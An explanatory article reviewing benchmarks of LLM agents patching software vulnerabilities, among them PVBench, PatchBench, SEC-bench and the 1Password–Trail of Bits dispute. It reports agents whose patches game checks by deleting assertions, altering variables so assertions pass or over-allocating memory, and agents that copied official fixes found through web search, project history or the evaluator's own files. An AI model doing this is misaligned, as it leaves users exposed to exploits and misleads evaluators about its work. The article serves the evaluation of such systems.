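The developers chose the last tag deliberately. They needed a label for single-digit strings, which are ambiguous because `'5'` is a character in `range('5', 'z')` and a number in `range(1, '5')`. The array tag was available because `range()` doesn't accept arrays. Its value of 7 also lets the code recognise both kinds of string by checking for a tag of at least 6.

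When it found such a tag, the faulty version added the two endpoints' tags. It treated the endpoints as numbers if the sum was below 12, twice the tag for a string, and as characters otherwise. This works for most mixed calls. A whole number and a letter give 4 + 6 = 10, a decimal number and a letter give 5 + 6 = 11, and a whole number and a one-digit string give 4 + 7 = 11. But a decimal number and a one-digit string give 5 + 7 = 12, so PHP tried to read the first character of 9.9, interpreted the bits that encode the number as a memory address, and crashed.

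PHP's developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each tag:

```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING)            /* faulty */
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)   /* fixed  */
```

The new condition is true whenever either endpoint is a number, so the function treats `'0'` as a number too.

The automated repair left the faulty sum in place and added a check to the code that handles characters, so the call raised an error instead of crashing. The patch failed the maintainers' test for the real fix, which makes this call and compares the printed result with the ten expected numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9.

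The expected result follows the PHP 8.3 rules that *Define proper semantics for range() function* (Banyard, 2023) set out before anyone reported the crash. These rules require errors for some inputs, such as arrays and infinite numbers, but not for a number paired with a digit in a string. Even `range(5, 'z')`, which pairs a number with a letter, produces only a warning.

This call crashed PHP in the vulnerable version, so the old test suite could not have included it and passed. The guard probably didn't break any call that had worked in that version.

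### Three kinds of fix test

PHP's fix test is an example of output checking, which 11 of the 20 projects use. These tests run the program on the exploit's input and compare its output with a stored copy of the expected output. One test for Exiv2, which reads photo metadata, specifies the exit code and messages the program should produce when it opens a malformed video file.

Four projects are libraries, and their exploits are short programs that call library functions in a particular order. The maintainers add a check after each call, which is called intermediate checking. In one test for HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, the call that used to trigger the flaw must now return the library's failure code.

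The other five projects run scripts, so an exploit can be a script that checks its own results. Yu and colleagues call this self checking. One CPython exploit is the call `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`. The maintainers' test for the fix requires this call to raise a `TypeError`, and requires the same error when `123` replaces `None`.

The second call in the CPython test is a simple variant of the proof of concept. But maintainers build fix tests from the original exploit, so the tests mainly check whether the program now handles that input correctly, not whether the flaw can be reached in other ways.

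### What it means to fail a fix test

All 1,250 rejected patches had stopped the original exploit, since otherwise they would not have reached the second stage. The 42.3% is therefore not the share of patches that an attacker could still get past. Yu and colleagues compared the rejected patches with the maintainers' fixes and sorted them by fault:

| Fault | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the program's specification | 680 | 54% |
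| Changes a different function from the maintainers' fix | 515 | 41% |
| Uses poor coding practice | 55 | 4% |

The 680 specification violations include the `range()` guard. Most are probably behaviour-breaking patches, where the repair system found the right part of the code but made the program respond wrongly.

The 515 patches to a different function are harder to classify. Yu and colleagues describe them as getting the root cause wrong. In one CPython case, a script deleted a list of field names that every syntax-tree object needs, then created such an object, and the interpreter crashed. The maintainers made CPython raise an error as soon as it finds the list missing. The repair system instead added a guard to the general-purpose function where the crash occurred. Patches like this may leave another route to the flaw, but the researchers didn't test them with PoC variants, so we don't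 know how many are still exploitable.

One of the 55 patches with poor coding practice was for a flaw in the compiler toolkit LLVM, where the sum of two numbers could exceed the largest value that a 64-bit integer can hold. The patch added the numbers and then checked whether the result was smaller than it should be. C++ compilers are allowed to assume that this kind of overflow never happens, so they may remove the check. The flaw could then return when LLVM is built with different compiler settings.

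False discovery rates were high for null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing, and for overflows of the stack, a region of memory. Yu and colleagues suggest that these flaws lend themselves to standard repairs, such as checking for a null pointer or limiting a length, which can stop the crash without correcting the mistake behind it.

### Whether a fix test can reject a good patch

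A fix test may require more than a correct repair, as some of the security tests in Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark do. Maintainers often produce the expected result by running their own fixed program on the exploit and saving its output, and several projects have scripts for this. The saved output can contain details that would be different with another correct fix. For example, a test for libxml2, a library that reads XML files, checks for a particular sentence about a circular definition, so a patch that detected the problem but worded the message differently would fail.

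Yu and colleagues defend the reliability of fix tests with a manual review of the 1,702 patches that passed:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the maintainers' fix | 1,266 | 74% |
| Correct, but uses more time or memory | 56 | 3% |
| Correct, but harder to understand or maintain | 208 | 12% |
| Wrong, because it gets around a check | 172 | 10% |

The objection concerns good patches that the tests rejected, and the 74% shows only that most of the accepted patches were good. The review of the 1,250 rejected patches doesn't answer the objection either, because it had no category for correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected. A patch that changes a different function from the one the maintainers changed, for example, is not always wrong.

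The 264 patches that the reviewers judged correct but not equivalent to the maintainers' fix are better evidence. These patches passed the tests, so the tests often allowed more than one solution. Some tests may still have been too narrow. A test that only the maintainers' own solution could pass would produce only false successes, so it would be hard to spot among the 59 vulnerabilities with that result.

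Some bad patches also pass the tests maintainers wrote for the real fix. The 172 wrong patches included some that allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that an out-of-bounds access no longer caused a crash. Others removed an assertion, a check that stops the program if a condition that should always hold is false, or changed a variable just before the assertion so that the check would pass.

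If every rejection was right, these 172 bring the number of wrong patches to 1,422 of the 2,952 that passed the first stage, or 48%. A more lenient count of only the 172 and the 680 specification violations gives 29%. Reviewers in the AI Cyber Challenge experiment, who judged patches by reading them, rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of another's. That experiment used different vulnerabilities, but the similar figures make it unlikely that overly strict tests explain most of the failures in PVBench.

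A fix test normally doesn't exist until someone has fixed the vulnerability, so a team deciding whether to merge a model's patch for a new flaw can't use one. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for evaluating repair systems, and leave generating such tests from scratch to future work.

### Newer models in three languages

The two models tested in PVBench date from spring 2025. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) applies the same kind of test to newer models. Its dataset has 112 bugs from 84 projects: 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Shi and Xing also worked on PVBench, and all ten of the newer dataset's C and C++ projects are also in PVBench. The Go and Rust bugs are therefore a better test of whether the earlier result holds elsewhere.

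Three Claude models each tried once to fix each bug, using OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the exploit. The researchers ran each exploit ten times against the patched program, because some flaws don't cause a crash every time.

| Model | Exploit stopped (of 112) | Old tests passed (of 112) | Fix test passed (of 112) | Share of exploit-stopping patches that failed the fix test |
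|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 (78%) | 109 | 49 (44%) | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (85%) | 106 | 54 (48%) | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90%) | 106 | 68 (61%) | 33% |

The models' improvement barely showed in the old tests, and Opus 4.7 passed slightly fewer of them than Sonnet 4 did. The last column includes patches that the old tests would have rejected, so it isn't quite the same measure as PVBench's false discovery rate. Without those patches, the rate for Opus 4.7 would be between 28% and 33%, compared with 42% in PVBench.

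Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.7, the number of exploits stopped rose by 14 and the number of maintainers' tests passed rose by 19. Le and colleagues conclude that the models improved much faster at stopping exploits than at passing the tests, but this is true only of the step from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The gap had narrowed by Opus 4.7 but was still large, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

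The researchers also argue that a patch that stops the exploit but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. This is too strong for their example, `range()`, where an error message is better than a crash, even though both are wrong. They give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, with an empty array. This is probably a slip caused by the name of tag 7, since PHP 8.3 rejects arrays before assigning tags and the bug report they cite has `range(9.9, '0')` in its title.

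### Nine ways to distort a benchmark

Most of the study is about how the design of a benchmark can change a model's score. Le and colleagues identify nine pitfalls:

| Pitfall | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Studies differ in whether they explain how to build and test the project | Scores are not comparable |
| The agent can search the web | It finds the official fix |
| The agent has the wrong file permissions | It reads the answer, or can't install what it needs |
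| Time limits or hidden delays interfere | The agent runs out of time |
| The agent's own tests clash with the evaluator's | A correct patch counts as a failure |
| The exploit alone decides success | A superficial patch counts as a repair |
| Exploits come in different formats | Some reveal much more about the flaw |
| The project's history is available | The agent finds the official fix or a similar one |
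| One programming language dominates | The results may not apply to others |

With Sonnet 4, instructions for building and testing C and C++ projects raised the number of exploits stopped from 18 to 23 out of 25. Build procedures vary widely between these projects, so an agent without instructions may struggle to test its own patch. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, where most projects use standard commands.

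Giving the model the exploit had a larger effect when the exploit was readable. In Go, where each exploit was a short program, the number of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore in stopping the known attack. In C and C++, where most exploits were data files that a model can't easily interpret, having them changed neither figure.

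#### Agents that found the official fix

Some agents could look up the official fix instead of working out the repair themselves. Le and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, a bug in a Go package for compressed files and left web search on. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests in a row, and the fourth fetched the official fix. It later reported that its patch followed an existing solution and cited the page.

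In another case, the bug description mentioned an earlier, related issue in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the project's history for that issue, found a commit with the same change as the official fix, and copied it almost line for line. A human developer might reasonably have done the same, but the result is weak evidence of whether the agent could have found the fix without help.

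The most direct leak came from an early version of the researchers' own test setup, where the agent could read every file in a folder that also held the evaluator's material. The agent found a configuration file that pointed to the official patch for a PHP bug, and its edits were identical to that patch.

A fix test can't detect this kind of copying, because the official fix passes the test that came with it. It also can't detect a patch that a model memorised during training, a concern Shen and colleagues raise about benchmarks built from public vulnerabilities. In their main experiments, Le and colleagues removed the project history and blocked access to the evaluator's files and the internet. They could not rule out memorisation, though they argue that a model relying mainly on remembered fixes would have passed more of the fix tests.

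#### A correct fix that counted as a failure

Other faults lowered the scores. Claude Code tried to send each command to a smaller model for a safety check but couldn't reach it through the researchers' network setup, so each command waited about two minutes before it ran. At that rate, 15 commands would have used up the study's usual 30-minute limit. The delay didn't appear in the agent's log, so the researchers could easily have blamed the model.

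In Fiber, a Go web framework, the agent repaired the flaw correctly and improved an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test in their fix. When the evaluation program tried to insert the maintainers' version, it couldn't find the lines it was supposed to replace, so it stopped and recorded a failure without running the test.

Such clashes affected as many as 32% of the bugs in one complete run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' changes. They found that SWE-bench and its multi-language version, two of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed, insert tests the same way without handling these clashes.

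## PatchBench and patches placed where the program crashes

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has one of the pitfalls on that list, judging patches by the exploit alone. It gave agents the code, a working exploit and a sanitizer report for each of 200 published vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. A patch passed if the program compiled and the exploit no longer triggered the sanitizer, with no functional tests.

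The best agent passed 34.0% of SEC-bench's tasks in 2025. In 2026, Shen and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on a later version of the benchmark with 300 tasks, and it passed 97.3%. This Codex is an OpenAI coding agent that shares its name with the older models in Pearce and colleagues' experiment. Shen and colleagues doubted that all of its patches were real repairs, so they built PatchBench, a harder benchmark with stricter checks.

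### What a SEC-bench pass is worth

In the SEC-bench run, 81% of Codex's patches edited a function on the stack trace, the list of functions running when the program crashed. This is often the right place, but in 92 of the 300 tasks the developers had fixed the flaw somewhere else. In those 92 tasks, 64% of Codex's patches edited a function on the trace and still stopped the exploit.

An edit on the trace doesn't prove that a patch is bad, because people disagree about where a root cause lies. In *RootSink*, Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026) showed two reviewers 53 places where one piece of the developers' fix had stopped a crash on its own. One reviewer called 68% of these places the defect itself, and the other called 92%.

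Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ContraFix*, provide more direct evidence. Two reviewers read every patch from two repair systems that had passed the original 200-task SEC-bench:

| System | Passed SEC-bench | Correct | Incomplete | Changed valid behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraFix, GPT-5-mini | 184 | 107 (58%) | 44 (24%) | 33 (18%) |
| AgenticRepair, GPT-5.2 | 150 | 47 (31%) | 22 (15%) | 81 (54%) |

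Liu and colleagues built ContraFix, but the reviewers didn't know which system had written each patch. One incomplete patch, for the multimedia toolkit GPAC, added a check to the function that appends a sample's size to a table, but not to other functions that update the table. A behaviour-breaking patch for the image library OpenJPEG rejected any file whose width, height and maximum colour value were not all on one line, although the format allows separate lines.

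ContraFix also generates variants of the exploit and accepts a patch only if it stops the variants that cause the same crash. Its 44 incomplete patches had therefore passed a stricter test than SEC-bench's. *P2Patch* (2026) goes further, attacking each patched program for up to four rounds. Later patches must also stop every new input that still exploits the patched program.

### A compiler error that crashes in the virtual machine

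One of the SEC-bench vulnerabilities, CVE-2022-1276, shows how a patch at the crash site can leave the flaw unfixed. It affects mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler translates a Ruby program into bytecode, simple instructions that a virtual machine runs.

The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. If there are 14 or fewer arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered slot for a value. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts that array in a single register. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine whether to read them from separate registers or from an array.

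In Ruby, an assignment such as `text[0, 3] = "new"` is a function call. Its arguments are the values in brackets and the new value on the right. Keyword arguments, which a caller passes by name, take up one more slot. A call with 13 ordinary arguments in the brackets can therefore have 15 in total, so the compiler should pack them into an array. But in this case the compiler packed them only if it found 14 ordinary arguments, so it left all 15 in separate registers. The virtual machine counted 15, so it treated an ordinary value as the array's address and read memory it should not have read.

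The maintainers fixed the compiler. In their commit message for *codegen.c*, they explained that the compiler must also pack the arguments when there are 13, because two more are coming. The agent instead added a check where the virtual machine crashed, to confirm that the first value was an array.

| Version | Assignment to part of a string | Similar assignment to part of an array |
|---|---|---|
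| Vulnerable | Reads out of bounds | Reads out of bounds |
| Agent's patch | No crash, but can use the wrong arguments | Reads out of bounds |
| Maintainers' patch | Packs the arguments correctly | Packs the arguments correctly |

The agent's patch passed because the exploit used the string assignment. Assigning to part of an array uses a different routine to read the arguments, which the agent hadn't changed, so the vulnerability remained exploitable. The patch also only partly repaired the string case. If the first argument is an array, it passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list. The program then continues with the wrong values and reports no error.

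OSV's public record, *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), also identifies the crash site. It describes an out-of-bounds read in `mrb_get_args`, the virtual machine's function for reading arguments, and doesn't mention the compiler.

Agents can trace this kind of error to its source. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque et al., 2026) describes another mruby flaw, in which the compiler lengthened an instruction after setting a jump's destination, so the jump landed in the middle of the instruction. Codex, running GPT-5.2, wrote a tool to display the bytecode, noticed that the destination was one byte off, and repaired the compiler. The paper's own system, Kumushi, was designed to find root causes, but it added a check where the program crashed.

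### How the tasks were built

PatchBench contains 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues started from ARVO, the collection of fuzzing crashes that Meta had used for AutoPatchBench. They kept only vulnerabilities whose stack trace included none of the functions that the developers' fix affected, so an agent could not find the repair site just by reading the trace.

They also required some distance between the fix and the crash. For each vulnerability, they recorded F_p, the functions running when the exploit first reached the code changed by the fix, and F_c, the functions running at the crash. The overlap between the two could be at most one half:

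ρ = |F_p ∩ F_c| / |F_p ∪ F_c| ≤ 1/2

For example, if the two lists contained ten different functions and shared three, the overlap would be 0.3 and the task would qualify.

The next steps made it harder for a model to reuse a published fix it had seen in training. The researchers reversed each fix to produce an edit that brought the flaw back. They then looked for the newest version of the project where this edit still applied, the exploit caused the same error and the developers' fix stopped it. After moving the flaw there, they rewrote the code around it by renaming variables, restructuring loops and sometimes moving a condition into a new function. The program behaved the same way, but the developers' fix no longer fitted the code.

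Finally, they checked every fix by hand and removed unrelated changes to produce reference patches. They discarded tasks where the supposed fix didn't address the flaw. In one such task, from the graphics library Skia, the commit listed as the fix had only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the exploit stopped working but the flaw remained.

### Exploit variants and harmless inputs

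Shen and colleagues generated test inputs with two kinds of fuzzing, running each for ten minutes per task. Directed fuzzing started from the original exploit, followed its path through the program to a chosen branch, and then took a different route. Undirected fuzzing explored the program more widely. Directed fuzzing found a median of 33 new ways to trigger each vulnerability, compared with 4 for undirected fuzzing.

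PatchBench then ran each input on the vulnerable program and on the version with the reference patch. An input that crashed only the vulnerable program counted as a PoC variant. This excluded crashes from unrelated bugs, which the reference patch would not have stopped. An input that crashed neither version counted as harmless.

An agent's patch had to pass four checks:

- No PoC variant, and not the original exploit either, triggers the sanitizer.
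- No harmless input triggers the sanitizer.
- Each harmless input produces the same final output as with the reference patch.
- The program passes every unit test that it passes with the reference patch.

The final output could be a decoded value, a file or the result of a library call. To avoid false alarms, the researchers ran the reference version three times and ignored inputs whose output varied.

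The agents could compile the program and replay the original exploit, but they could not see the variants, the harmless inputs or the reference patch. They were instructed to write a functionally correct fix for the root cause.

### Results for the agents

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original exploit in 97.2% of the tasks and every variant of it in 81.7%, but it solved only 59.2% of the tasks. The table includes six of the 11 agents, with counts calculated from the published percentages. OpenHands is an open-source agent framework. Team Atlanta built Atlantis and Theori built RoboDuck for the AI Cyber Challenge.

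| Agent | Stopped the original exploit (of 213) | Still crashed on a variant | Stopped every variant but failed another check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 33 | 48 | 126 (59.2%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 208 | 47 | 40 | 121 (56.8%) |
| Atlantis, both models above | 196 | 45 | 48 | 103 (48.4%) |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 166 | 36 | 36 | 94 (44.1%) |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 205 | 56 | 59 | 90 (42.3%) |
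| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 99 | 14 | 22 | 63 (29.6%) |
| All 11 agents (2,343 attempts) | 1,948 | 405 | 481 | 1,062 (45.3%) |

Across all 11 agents, 21% of the patches that stopped the original exploit still let a variant crash the program. These patches are still exploitable, although a sanitizer error shows only that an input can trigger the flaw, and a real attack may need more work. Another 25% stopped every variant but failed a check on the program's behaviour. Most of these are behaviour-breaking patches, and some of the still-exploitable patches also changed the program's behaviour.

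On average, the agents stopped the original exploit in 83.1% of the tasks and solved 45.3%. Shen and colleagues report the ratio of these figures as a 1.83-fold inflation in scores based on the exploit alone. Such scores can also rank agents incorrectly. In OpenHands, GPT-5 stopped 39 more exploits than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved four fewer tasks.

Shen and colleagues don't report how many patches stopped the exploit and passed the unit tests but still crashed on a variant. Their totals imply that this happened with between 10% and 18% of the Codex patches that passed both checks. In the Kumushi study, Wang and colleagues report results for Codex with GPT-5.2 on 178 vulnerabilities, including some fixed on the stack trace. Of the 174 patches that stopped the exploit and passed the developers' tests, 21 (12%) still crashed on a variant.

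Unit tests also missed many of the changes in behaviour. In PatchBench, 18 of Codex's patches passed every check except the output comparison. The researchers read all 18 and found that each was wrong, so the comparison had correctly rejected them.

#### Common mistakes

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original exploit but failed a later test. In 41 of them, it added an incomplete check near the crash site. One was for RDKit, a chemistry library, where Codex enlarged a list just before the point where the list had overflowed. Other inputs carried the same bad values to different lists, which could still overflow. Only 33 of the 81 patched programs crashed on a variant of the exploit, so at least 8 of the 41 patches with incomplete checks stopped every variant the fuzzers found and instead failed a test of the program's behaviour.

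Some patches prevented the crash but changed the result. In Assimp, a library for reading 3D models, a loop skipped certain faces without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces in the finished model. In nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, an agent called Buttercup removed the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections.

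#### Tasks that no agent solved

Between them, the 11 agents solved 146 of the 213 tasks, 20 more than Codex solved alone. Overly strict tests may explain some of the 67 tasks that no agent solved, but the review of Codex's 18 rejected patches makes this unlikely for most of them.

The agents could spend up to $5 per task, except Atlantis, which could spend $20. To test whether this limit was holding the agents back, the researchers raised it to $25 for three of them. Codex solved five more tasks with up to $15 and none beyond that, for a final score of 61.5%. Claude Code improved from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. At the higher limit, the agents ran out of money on at most 1.4% of the tasks. The extra money may have helped so little because the agents were given only the original exploit, which most patches had already stopped.

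The systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than general-purpose agents using the same models. Shen and colleagues blame workflows that made sense for weaker models, such as an Atlantis component that limits every patch to a single function. RoboDuck often failed earlier because it ended a run if it could not apply its patch.

### Hard tasks and short fuzzing runs

PatchBench's failure rates don't apply to vulnerabilities in general, because its tasks are harder than usual. Of the 1,162 repair sites that Sijwali and colleagues had tested, 413 (36%) were in functions outside the stack trace. PatchBench uses only vulnerabilities of this kind, and then excludes some for being too close to the crash. However, Liu and colleagues also found many superficial patches on SEC-bench, which doesn't select for distance from the crash, although they tested weaker models.

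The benchmark covers only C and C++ flaws that a sanitizer can detect. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have produced better patches. Raising the spending limit didn't test this.

Ten minutes of fuzzing can miss variants, so some patches that counted as solved may still be exploitable. Shen and colleagues reviewed the accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left the root cause partly unfixed. Excluding those patches, Codex repaired about 117 of the 213 vulnerabilities, or 55%.

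Patches still need to be read even after longer fuzzing. The variants in the Kumushi study came from 12 hours of fuzzing per vulnerability, and 153 of Codex's patches survived them. Three reviewers then judged by majority vote that 34 of these patches (22%) treated only a symptom. Some of the flaws left behind may be impossible to exploit in practice, since the fuzzing had not produced a crash, but a later change to the program could make them reachable.

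Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one when a new flaw has no reference patch. This would catch accidental changes, but would also flag behaviour that a correct patch should change.

### Patches that resemble the historical fix

Shen and colleagues also looked for signs of memorised fixes on SEC-bench. They measured how closely each agent's patch resembled the developers' patch with a score called DiffBLEU:

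DiffBLEU = 0.3 B + 0.3 B_w + 0.2 A + 0.2 D

B measures how many short sequences of code the two patches share, and B_w does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if`. A compares the structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how data moves through it. The score treats added and removed lines separately and ignores comments and the wording of messages. Shen and colleagues labelled a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75.

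| Model | Model alone | Model in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (OpenHands) | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches were above the threshold. In one case from OpenEXR, a library for image files, Codex added the same check as the developers in the same place, with the same return value, but it worded the error message differently and changed the limit of a loop.

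To test the threshold, three researchers labelled 100 patches by hand, and DiffBLEU raised no false alarms. But they judged only whether two patches were similar, which doesn't show that a model had memorised one of them. A missing bounds check often has one obvious repair, and two programmers working independently might write nearly the same line. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify what a model memorised, because the training data is secret.

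The agents' higher scores are also ambiguous. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the project helps a model recall the fix. It could equally help the model work out the fix and write it in the project's usual style. The models working alone saw only the code around the flaw and couldn't test their patches, so they may have made more mistakes, which would lower their similarity scores.

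On PatchBench, the share of patches above the similarity threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Memorisation would explain the drop, because the researchers had rewritten the code to make remembered fixes useless. But they had also chosen vulnerabilities whose repair sites are hard to find, and about 40% of the patches changed entirely different places from the reference patch. This would have lowered similarity even without memorisation.

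A better test would compare equally difficult vulnerabilities from before and after a model's training data ends. Lee and colleagues tried this with 15 vulnerabilities from each period. GPT-4o repaired five of the older ones and six of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku repaired three older and two newer. The differences were not statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a sizeable effect.

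## The dispute over 1Password's study of 6,080 patches

Evaluations can also avoid memorised fixes by using vulnerabilities that are probably too recent to be in the models' training data. In August 2026, researchers at 1Password, a security software company, published a study of patches for six such vulnerabilities. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had fixed the flaw without side effects in 26.0% of attempts. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits responded with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* (2026). The firm reanalysed about half of the same patches and found that 86% stopped the exploit.

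Both companies have a stake in the dispute. 1Password used the study to launch a research team, Off-by-1 Labs. Trail of Bits and OpenAI run Patch the Planet, a project in which engineers direct agents that write patches for open-source software, and the 1Password paper criticised one of those patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) promoted the project partly by citing 37 patches that maintainers had already merged. According to *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026), Hussain and all three of the 1Password paper's authors had previously worked at Trail of Bits.

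### Three modes and nine prompts

FLAWED stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, chose serious vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Java framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each official fix had to involve several files, functions or code paths. The vulnerabilities became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, and the research began on 20 May. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team wanted flaws that defenders would need to fix quickly and might therefore use a language model to patch.

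The agents worked in three modes. In one-shot mode, they wrote a patch without compiling or running anything. In validator-assisted mode, they could check a patch and revise it, and in free-form mode, they could explore the project as they liked. For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine prompts, which differed in tone, instructions and accuracy. Two recommended the wrong fix.

Each model wrote 20 patches for every combination of vulnerability, mode and prompt, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 attempts because a separate check of the agents' transcripts found signs that they had looked for the official fix. This left 6,080.

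The model that had written each patch and its competitor both graded it against the official fix. The model that had written the patch started afresh with a different prompt. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two sets of grades. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the first two figures below, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the other three.

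| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw with no unwanted change | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Did not fix the flaw and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The last three outcomes add up, apart from rounding, to the 53.9% that 1Password reported as failures. Most of these patches left the original vulnerability open. The 53.9% is a share of all attempts, not of patches that had passed the functional tests, so it isn't comparable to the 29% for the Java patches or the 42% in PVBench.

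Some press coverage mixed up the study's categories. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported that 47% of patches succeeded without introducing new problems, but a figure that high must include the patches that changed the program's behaviour.

### Patches that closed only part of the flaw

More than a third of the patches that graders counted as fixes were fragile, meaning they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, text from a user could reach an evaluator that runs code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the text so that the evaluator would treat them as ordinary characters. This stopped the exploit, but another input might still get through. A proper fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one.

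eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* quotes Hoodlet as saying that, without the fragile patches, only about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the underlying problem. He probably meant 17% of all patches, since removing a third of the 26.0% leaves about 17%.

The paper's case study, which is separate from the six vulnerabilities, shows how a patch can miss one of the routes to a flaw. In freenginx, an offshoot of the nginx web server that can run Perl code, Perl could destroy a callback (a piece of code stored for later use) before freenginx had used it. This could happen along three paths through the program. An agent directed by a Trail of Bits engineer wrote a patch that closed only two of them. An exploit that used either of those two would have failed, making the repair look complete.

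The patch also caused a new crash. It kept the callback alive so that freenginx could use it later, but if the request timed out first, freenginx made the request unusable before releasing the callback. Releasing the callback could then run Perl code that still tried to use the request. The maintainer closed the agent's pull request and wrote a fix that covered all three paths, but that fix introduced the same crash. Trail of Bits accepts the paper's criticism of its patch.

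### The effect of wrong guidance

The models did much worse when the prompt was wrong about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it. Kelly, citing a report in The Register, says the models fixed the flaw in 65.0% of attempts with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. A developer who is unsure of the cause may do better to leave the guess out of the prompt.

These rates seem to include fixes that changed the program's behaviour, because 1Password reports a rate of only 31% for clean fixes with correct guidance. With wrong guidance, its clean-fix rate is 15%, almost the same as the broader rate. These figures would mean that nearly all the fixes written with wrong guidance were clean, compared with fewer than half of those written with correct guidance. This is odd, and the two sources may have defined their categories differently. On both measures, the rate is much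 lower with wrong guidance.

In practice, someone can easily give an agent wrong guidance without realising it. For example, the public record of the mruby vulnerability in the previous section lists the function that crashed but not the compiler that caused the error. Someone who gave an agent that record and told it to repair the function would be pointing it to the wrong code.

### How Trail of Bits arrived at 86%

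Trail of Bits objected to including the results from misleading prompts in the headline figure, not to testing them. The two misleading prompts account for 22% of the data, so the average depends partly on how often the researchers chose to mislead the agents. Agents could not build or run code in 36% of the data, including some of the attempts with misleading prompts. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, although higher ones were available. CyberScoop adds that the study did not test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

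For its own count, Trail of Bits excluded the attempts with misleading prompts, those without testing, and those in which the agent had consulted the official fix. This left 3,067 patches, of which 2,634 (86%) stopped the supplied exploit.

A complete repair must block that exploit, so at most 86% of these patches were complete repairs. Some of the 2,634 that blocked it may have left another path open or broken a legitimate feature, as many patches in PatchBench did. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit doesn't establish a complete repair, but it doesn't report how many of the 3,067 patches were clean fixes. The post also introduces instructions that require agents checking patches to test at least one variant of the original attack.

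The rates vary with both the prompts and the definition of success:

| Source | Attempts included | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSecurityPlanet | All 6,080 | Clean fix that is not fragile | about 17% |
| 1Password | All 6,080 | Clean fix | 26.0% |
| 1Password | Correct guidance only | Clean fix | 31% |
| 1Password | All 6,080 | Flaw fixed and no new vulnerability | 46.1% |
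| Kelly | Correct guidance only | Flaw fixed | 65.0% |
| Trail of Bits | Testing allowed, no wrong guidance | Supplied exploit stopped | 86% |

Counting only prompts with correct guidance raises the clean-fix rate from 26% to 31%, so the misleading prompts explain little of the gap between 26% and 86%. The definition of success probably explains most of it. The ban on testing may also contribute, because the 31% appears to include attempts in which the agents couldn't run anything. Publishing the clean-fix rate for the 3,067 patches would show how much the ban contributes.

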